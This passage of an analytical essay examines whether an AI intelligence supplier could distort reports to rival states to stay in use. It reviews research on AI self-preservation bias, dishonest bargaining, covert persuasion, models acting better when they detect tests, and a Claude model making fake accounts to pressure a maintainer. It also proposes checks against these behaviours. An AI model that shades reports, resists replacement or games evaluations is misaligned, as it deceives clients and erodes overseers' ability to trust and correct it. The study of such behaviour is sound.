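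In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and put them to eight models, varying the wording and the country that the model advised. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on the model. But a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of these questions. Chance may therefore explain much of what a model did in one or two of Payne's 21 games.

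The benchmark tests recommendations, not honesty, but the inconsistency also matters for shading, because a client can't detect a small slant in a single report if honest estimates change from one run to the next. The answers also depended on who was asking, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Two rivals who consulted the same model might therefore get incompatible advice, even if the model had no plan to divide them.

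### Advisers and hagglers with something to gain

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) turned Crawford and Sobel's model of a biased adviser into a test of eight models and logged 39,569 messages. The truth was again a number between 0 and 1. The adviser's upward bias went from 0.01, where the theory lets it distinguish at most seven ranges, to 0.12, where it can distinguish only two. Left to themselves, the models usually gave an exact figure rather than a range, and that figure was the truth plus their own bias. With a bias of 0.12 and a true value of 0.50, they would report 0.62.

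The models gained nothing by exaggerating, because a listener who knows the bias can correct for it. Telling them to maximise their own payoff, rather than that honesty was important, made almost no difference.

Some models did better when the researchers told them how many ranges to use. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named one of the ranges that the theory prescribes in at least 84% of its messages, and GPT-5.5 did so in at least 65%. The four models that didn't reason at length before answering almost never did. The successful models may have remembered a textbook formula instead of working out the ranges. They also had no reason to be vague, because the listener was a statistical program that had already learned how each model's messages related to the truth. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what models would do where vagueness would benefit them.

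An AI with this habit might understate every lead by 8 when reporting to A. A could correct for this if it had seen many reports alongside the true gaps, as the program had. But governments seldom learn the true gap without fighting, so A might never discover the bias. A swing player's bias would also be much larger than any in the test.

Models are less open when they haggle. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with 80 trials per model in each of four conditions. In two conditions, only one side knew the worst price the other would accept. Another language model rated the informed side's honesty on a scale where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true and 4 is fully helpful. The average ratings fell between 1.0 and 1.3. In one trial, a seller that could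 have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a fair price. The uninformed side tended to be slightly too trusting.

Even so, the uninformed side took between 58% and 70% of the gains from trade. Because it didn't know what the informed side could accept, it opened with a demand beyond that side's limit about two-thirds of the time. The informed side then gave way, perhaps because it knew a deal was possible. An AI that knows more than its client and is willing to mislead the client may still fail to profit.

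This changed when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for profit. As a buyer, it pushed prices down by about 45% of the available gains, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. As a seller, it pushed prices up by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72. With one method, the average price was more than the goods were worth to the buyer. When the researchers removed the written messages and left only the offers, the trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared, so that advantage had come mainly from its messages.

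Nobody had rewarded the model for lying. A company that trained its intelligence product on whether clients renewed their contracts might likewise make it dishonest without meaning to. But the experiment tested only one small model, and a language model did most of the scoring. The only human check was by one of the researchers, on 20 trials.

Training can also make a model more persuasive. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used old debates to build games in which one model tries to move another towards a claim. Stronger models moved the listener further. After training on these games, a model with only 3 billion parameters did about as well as large ones, and its skill carried over to other listening models. Forty-five people reviewed 149 of the exchanges, and their judgements suggested that the listener changed its mind in reasonable ways. However,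 nobody had told the listener how the speaker chose its messages, so it had little reason to discount them.

### Whether people notice

Most of those experiments used machines as listeners, but officials are people. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using a search page or a chatbot. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". They told some chatbots to promote these books, and told others to do so without being noticed. Afterwards they asked participants which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of correct answers, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

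| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promoting them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promoting them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoting them and hiding it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Open promotion raised this by about 41 percentage points and hidden promotion by about 21, so hiding the promotion cut the chatbot's influence by about half. An AI that had to avoid suspicion would probably also have to distort its estimates less. Even a small distortion could be profitable. In the contest where the lead matters but luck plays some part, making a true gap of 12 look like 10 raises the most A would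 pay from 29 to 37.

The warning and the labels didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, which is discouraging for a government that hopes knowing its supplier has an interest will be enough to protect it. But the stakes were tiny, as most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. There was also no right answer. And because the chatbots were instructed to persuade, the experiment doesn't show whether they would choose to do so on their own.

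Officials have more at stake than a book, but they may still trust a model too readily. Mazarr (2026) warns in *AI as Strategist* of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand a difficult judgement to a model. He ran only a few trials, with three chatbots, and describes them as anecdotal.

A swing player also needs both rivals to deal with it, and people seem willing to share one AI go-between. In Yang and Nyarko's *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), 344 participants negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. In half of the experiment, a model then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a better deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. Pairs adopted the proposal 87% of the time. Participants with the go-between also rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those without one.

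This go-between was honest, and its proposals mostly added new terms without changing the price. Participants could keep their original deal if they disliked the new one, so they risked little by trusting the model. A rival that pays for support because of a false report has no such protection. But the experiment suggests that opponents will listen to the same AI even when neither can see what the other tells it, which is the position a dishonest go-between would want.

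### Models that judge their own replacements

An AI might slant its reports just to stay in use. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the test scores of an AI system in use and of a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. Thirteen models favoured themselves both times in more than 40% of cases. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of xAI's Grok 4. When models were the system in use, they often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed when they were the replacement.

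Models in danger of being replaced played down their competitor's lead most when the replacement was less than 2 percentage points better. This resembles a third party making a contest look closer than it is, except that the model is one of the two contestants. The question also gave the scores, so the model couldn't misstate the gap and could only argue about whether it mattered.

Some reluctance to switch was reasonable, since models with no role to defend also tended to keep the old system when the gap was small. The models may also have been playing the role they were assigned. Telling one Qwen model to put the company's interests above its own cut its rate from 77% to 48%, and telling it to accept replacement cut it to 32%. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, though. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged real competitors, it often agreed to be replaced by models with worse scores.

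Models have also been dishonest outside games and role-play. During a security test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, a Claude model set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. Anthropic published its own assessment in October and treated the behaviour as serious dishonesty. The model deceived an outsider rather than a client who had asked it for an estimate. A model that will deceive one real person might well deceive another, although it is easier to imagine a model cutting corners to finish a task than corrupting the task itself.

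### A direct test

There appears to be no published experiment on whether an AI makes a contest look closer in order to stay needed. The experiment suggested earlier, in which a paid third player reports on each rival to the other, could test this with an AI as the third player. The AI would get a file on each rival containing unit counts, repair records and intercepted messages. The files would point to strengths of 60 for A and 40 for B, but be ambiguous enough that an honest analyst could be wrong by a few points. People playing the rivals would offer real money for the AI's continued help.

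Every run would use the same evidence, but the terms of the AI's contract would vary. In some runs the contract would continue whatever the AI reported. In others it would continue only if the rivals thought the contest was close, or only if they thought it was lopsided. The AI would learn the terms from background documents and would not be told to protect the contract.

| The contract continues | Accurate AI | AI that always overstates the enemy | AI trying to stay in use |
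|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the AI reports | Tells both the gap is about 20 | Tells A it is smaller and B it is larger | Tells both it is about 20 |
| Only if the contest looks close | Tells both it is about 20 | Tells A it is smaller and B it is larger | Tells both it is smaller |
| Only if the contest looks lopsided | Tells both it is about 20 | Tells A it is smaller and B it is larger | Tells both it is larger |

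The rivals' names and the order of the files should change at random, since models give different advice to different countries. Some runs should include an approaching renewal date, because GPT-5.2 behaved so differently under a deadline. The AI should also face clients who have already said what they believe, so that the researchers can tell whether it is trying to gain leverage or to please the client. If estimates of the gap typically vary by about 5 points between runs, 100 runs under each contract would usually be enough to detect a shift of 2 points, and 400 to detect a shift of 1.

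The researchers would give the same files to another copy of the model that had no contract at stake, to check whether the AI could have reported accurately. They would also compare the rivals' offers with those of people who had received accurate figures, to see whether the AI's reports led to better offers.

The worry would gain strong support if the reported gap shrank when the contract depended on a close contest and grew when it depended on a lopsided one, while the copy with nothing to lose still reported a gap near 20. A mere habit would be unlikely to produce errors in opposite directions. If the rivals also offered more as a result, the experiment would meet all four conditions (gain, knowledge, belief and payment), which none of the historical cases did.

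If the AI gave the same estimates under every contract, that would count against the worry, particularly if it could shade them well when instructed to, which would suggest it had the ability but not the inclination. The result would be less reassuring if the AI had realised it was in a test. Migliarini and colleagues found that telling one reasoning model it was being evaluated cut its rate of favouring itself from 33% to 20%. If the AI shaded its estimates but the rivals offered no more than people given accurate figures did, it would be dishonest without gaining leverage. If it shaded them only when told to keep the contract, the people writing its instructions would be a more urgent concern than any aim of its own.

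## How rivals can check a supplier of intelligence

The fifth premise is that nobody catches the AI making a lopsided contest look close. If its clients find out before they give it anything, it gains nothing. Rivals who combined several checks would probably catch a large or habitual exaggeration. But every check has a weakness that a careful supplier could exploit, and some checks work badly between enemies.

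### Comparing notes

The supplier has told A that B's strength is 56 and told B that A's strength is 44, so the simplest check is for the rivals to show each other their reports. Both would see the lie and know to ignore the supplier, though neither would learn how strong the other is.

Each rival would like to see the other's report without showing its own. If A shows B the figure of 56, B learns that A overrates B and can hold out for better terms. If B shows A the figure of 44, A stops trusting the supplier and raises its demands. A will tell B that the figure is too low, but A would say so even if it were accurate, so B may keep believing the figure and refuse the new demands. The rivals would therefore have to exchange reports simultaneously.

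Rivals also have reasons to forge reports. Suppose an honest supplier has told A that B's strength is 40. B could show A a fake report in the supplier's name that puts A's strength at 44. A knows this is wrong, concludes that the supplier is a liar and discards a correct estimate of B. A digital signature on every report would prevent this, although B could still hide a genuine report that it didn't want A to see.

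The rivals could instead insist that the supplier send them both the same document, with a figure for each side. The supplier could then no longer fool both, but it could still fool A. If the document gives A 60 and B 56, B sees the error and keeps quiet, because A's mistake gets B a better settlement. A would still pay up to 38 for the third party's neutrality.

A supplier has commercial reasons to resist such a rule. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2023) models a seller whose customers compete with one another, such as an online platform that sells merchants information about shoppers. Each customer gains by making the right choice and loses when its competitors do the same, so it is more profitable for the seller to advise one customer correctly and mislead the others. The seller can also charge a customer that learns nothing useful, by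 threatening to inform its competitors. Customers stop following advice that is wrong too often, which limits how much the seller can mislead them, and this limit gets tighter as competition gets fiercer.

### Asking a second supplier

A second supplier helps most if it wants A to know what the first one hides. Milgrom and Roberts proved in 1986 that the truth comes out if the client can verify the suppliers' evidence and, whatever the truth is, at least one supplier wants the client to know it (summarised in *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011). A therefore needs a supplier that would gain by proving the contest lopsided, as the American Army and Navy would have during the missile gap.

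Without verifiable evidence, the suppliers' interests matter even more. *A model of expertise* (2001) studies a decision maker who consults two biased experts, one after the other. Consulting both is never worthwhile if they are biased in the same direction, but always worthwhile if their biases are opposite. Experts with opposite biases may reveal the whole truth if they can answer each other in a longer debate.

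A client who wants to know about more than one matter can also ask each supplier about the one on which it has no reason to lie. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two suppliers can then usually reveal everything through talk alone, however far their interests are from the client's. Suppose one company sells anti-tank weapons, another sells air defences, and A's spending on either doesn't reduce its spending on the other. A should ask the first company about B's aircraft and the second about B's tanks. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simple version with people in a laboratory and found that two senders conveyed more information than one.

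This doesn't work if A's two suppliers are both swing players. They both charge more when B's total strength looks closer to A's, and neither cares how B splits that total between tanks and aircraft. A could believe what they said about the split, but neither would have a reason to tell the truth about the total.

Competition can even reduce what a client learns. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of patients. Half of the patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can reveal which patients its own drug suits. If neither does, each sells to 25% of all patients, and if both do, each sells to 34%. But if only one does, its sales fall to 20% and its competitor's rise to 40%, because most of the patients who always buy learn that its drug won't suit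 them and choose the other. Both companies therefore stay silent. If each could also test the other's drug, each would want to reveal which patients it doesn't suit, and all the information could be revealed.

Gentzkow and Kamenica proved that competition between suppliers is guaranteed not to reduce information only if each supplier, acting alone, could reveal as much as all of them together. A government that gives one company its satellite photographs and another its intercepted messages does not meet this condition, and would do better to give both companies everything. Even then, the companies are only guaranteed to reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, which may be very little if both profit from a close contest.

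Experiments offer mild support for using competing suppliers. Wu and Ye (2023), in *Competition in persuasion*, compared one sender with two competing senders who moved in turn, and found that the two revealed more information overall. But the senders were people, and nothing suggests they had learned their habits from the same source, so the result may not apply to suppliers that have.

AI models from different suppliers often make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that their errors always rose and fell together. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

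If three suppliers make errors of the same typical size, averaging their answers cuts that size by 42% when the errors are uncorrelated, by 32% when the correlation is 0.2, and by only 8% when it is 0.77. Averaging does not remove a slant that all three share. The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models are, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But newer models may not be any more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions and found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

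Two vendors may also sell products built on the same base model, the general-purpose model that a company adapts for a particular use. If both tell A that B has 56, their estimates are not independent. A should ask which base model each product uses before treating their agreement as confirmation.

### Scoring forecasts

A could also pay the supplier according to how accurately it forecasts events. The usual penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

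Suppose A and B are about to fight, and the supplier knows that A has a 98% chance of winning. To make the contest look close, the supplier would have to forecast only a 69% chance.

| Forecast that A will win | Penalty if A wins | Penalty if A loses | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 69% | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The lie does better if A unexpectedly loses, but that happens only 2% of the time. In general, if the real chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the average penalty into two parts:

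(*p* − *f*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first part is zero only when the forecast equals the real chance. The second part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can't change it by misreporting. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can never expect to do better than by reporting what they believe. Many natural rules aren't proper. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and result, a supplier that believed the chance was 98% would expect a smaller penalty for reporting 100%.

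Penalizing a single forecast can't deter much lying. The lie is worth up to 53 to the third party and raises the average penalty by about 0.084, so A would have to charge about 630 per point of penalty to cancel the gain. An honest supplier would then owe about 605 if A happened to lose, which is six times the value of the prize. If A spread the charge over 100 forecasts, it would fall to about 6 per point, which a supplier could bear.

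Wars are too rare to provide 100 forecasts, and their results come long after A has paid. A would have to ask about smaller events that depend on B's strength, such as how many aircraft B will get into the air during next month's exercise. If the supplier gave each of ten unrelated events of this kind a 69% chance, and all ten happened, the probability of that result by its own figures would be about 2%. The test works only if A chooses questions that the supplier can't answer accurately while keeping up the lie. Asking for the date of B's next parade wouldn't help, because a supplier can forecast that perfectly and still exaggerate the size of B's army.

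### Forecasts that change the result

Scoring rules of this kind also assume that a forecast has no effect on the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when it does, the forecast with the best expected score is generally inaccurate. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would turn out to be accurate. But under the paper's formula for how readers react, the AI would get its best Brier score by saying that a run was certain, because the chance of one would then be about 95%, and a nearly certain event is easy to forecast well.

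An AI scored on its forecasts of whether A and B will go to war has a similar incentive. It could tell only B that the gap is 4, so that B refuses any terms A would accept, and then confidently forecast the war.

A supplier can also steer its client away from events that would test its forecasts. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on one road hard to predict and falsely warns of a bad jam there. Drivers take another road, where traffic is easier to predict, and nobody finds out whether the warning was right. Similarly, if the supplier tells A that it has only a 69% chance of winning a war, A will probably settle, and nobody can check the forecast against the war's outcome.

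One partial remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each thing A might do, such as fighting or settling. Because each forecast takes A's choice as given, it can't change the result by changing that choice. But A will see the result of only the choice it makes, so the supplier can still lie about the other. Boeken and colleagues describe a correction that gives more weight to results from choices the client was unlikely to make. It works only if the client sometimes makes each choice, and no government should start a war at random to test its forecaster.

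A could instead give the supplier a share of its own results, so that the supplier loses when A makes a bad decision. Boeken and colleagues show that this can align the supplier's interests with A's. But the third party gains so much from the lie that it would need a share of about 80%, which would leave A with little reason to hire it.

Better scoring rules exist for yes-or-no questions. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as the client likes, if there is a limit to how much the forecast affects the event. They also proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, as when a war can end in victory for either side, a stalemate or a settlement.

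### Pay and tenure

It may be easier to remove the reward for lying than to punish the lie. Suppose A agrees to pay the third party a fixed 20 for its reports and support, whatever the reports say. If 30% of contests are close, the support is worth an average of 23.9 to A, so A comes out slightly ahead.

| What A agrees to pay | Third party reports a gap of 20 | Third party reports a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
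| Whatever the support seems to be worth | 8 | 61 |
| 20, whatever the report | 20 | 20 |
| 20, and another 20 next year if the contest looks close | 20 | 40 |

A flat fee removes the gain from lying only if A must pay it whatever the third party reports. When the price was fixed at 34.5 but A could refuse to buy, the third party still gained by calling lopsided contests close. Renewable contracts create the same problem, because a government that thinks it is far ahead may see no point in renewing a contract for intelligence about a weak enemy. The supplier therefore has a reason to exaggerate the enemy's strength. A fixed term removes that reason only until the supplier starts to think about the next contract.

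The two sides also have to agree on the fee before the third party knows the gap. A third party that already knew the contest was close would demand much more than 20. Even after signing, it might break the agreement if the contest turned out to be close, since B would offer up to 61 for its support.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much pay and supervision can affect what auditors report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 industrial plants. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For half the plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. An independent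 agency also made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, and in the second year auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

These changes cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The same auditors reported more honestly at plants under the new rules than at other plants, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much the flat fee would have achieved without the repeat visits.

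Repeat checks could work well on an AI that counts equipment. If it reports 56 launchers for every 40 that exist, 29% of the launchers it lists are false. Analysts who examined 20 of them at random would have about one chance in 800 of finding no false ones, provided they could recognise a false one. A claim that B's officers are excellent is harder to check. Duflo and colleagues' inspectors could walk into the factory, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, but an enemy army is unlikely to allow that.

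The auditors wanted money, but an AI might want something else, such as access to A's secret networks. Suppose A will grant this access only if it thinks B is close behind. The AI then gains by making the contest look close, even if its fee is fixed. A could decide the AI's access in advance, regardless of what it reports, but if the contest really were close, A might then turn down help worth up to 23. A could avoid this loss by giving the extra access to a system other than the one that reported the danger, if the two systems have no common interest.

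### Reading the record

Rivals have reason to trust a supplier less if it has never reported a lopsided contest, as in the reputation example. If 70% of contests are lopsided, an honest supplier has about a 1 in 400 chance of reporting five close contests in a row.

But five annual reports on the same two rivals shouldn't be counted as five separate contests, because the balance between them may hardly change from year to year. Governments may also buy intelligence mainly when they already have reason to worry, so an honest supplier could have a record of mostly alarming reports. The check works best on a supplier with many clients, and those clients would have to share what it told them.

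A should also look at where the estimates cluster. In Gujarat, many of the false pollution readings were just below the legal limit, probably because they drew less attention there than readings far below it. Similarly, a careful swing player supplying the estimates might report a gap of 7 or 8 suspiciously often, because reporting a gap much below 7 would earn it only a little more and could start a war.

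If the supplier is an AI, A can also test it with a question whose answer A already knows. A could collect the evidence an outsider would have about A's own forces, change the names and ask the AI how strong they are. An AI that overstates every army by 16 would answer 76 instead of 60, and A could then subtract 16 from the AI's estimates of B. But an AI that exaggerates only when it has something to gain would pass if it recognised the test. Findings from late 2026 suggest that an AI's behaviour in tests is an uncertain guide to its behaviour in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs,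 but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

A would therefore do better to hide its tests among ordinary requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested new OpenAI models on real conversations that users had begun with earlier models. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for tests that used deliberately difficult prompts. The conversations were ordinary chats, and the largest errors arose because the tests imitated the models' tools poorly. Such errors would matter more for an AI that searches intelligence files.

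### Separating estimates from profit

Some institutions separate the people who make an estimate from those who profit from it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang (2011) of a credit-rating agency where one team issued ratings and another monitored them internally. The monitoring team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately, and the difference in accuracy between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

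A government could similarly refuse to take estimates of its rival's strength from a company that sells it weapons, or from an AI that gets more authority when the threat grows. Militaries are in one respect moving away from separating these roles, since a single product such as Maven now does the work of several older systems. Separation also removes only the motive to exaggerate, and estimates can be wrong for other reasons. During the missile gap, the CIA greatly overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have, even though it did not sell missiles itself.

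Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) showed, according to Gentzkow and Kamenica, that a client may do better with two advocates who have opposite interests than with one neutral analyst. This applies when information takes effort to gather and nobody can observe how hard an analyst works. Each advocate has a reason to search, while the neutral analyst gets paid whether or not they search. A could reward one team for finding evidence that B is strong and another for finding evidence that B is weak. But if both teams rely on the same AI to read the files, they may start with the same wrong count of B's launchers, and a team will have a reason to question it only if the error hurts its own case.
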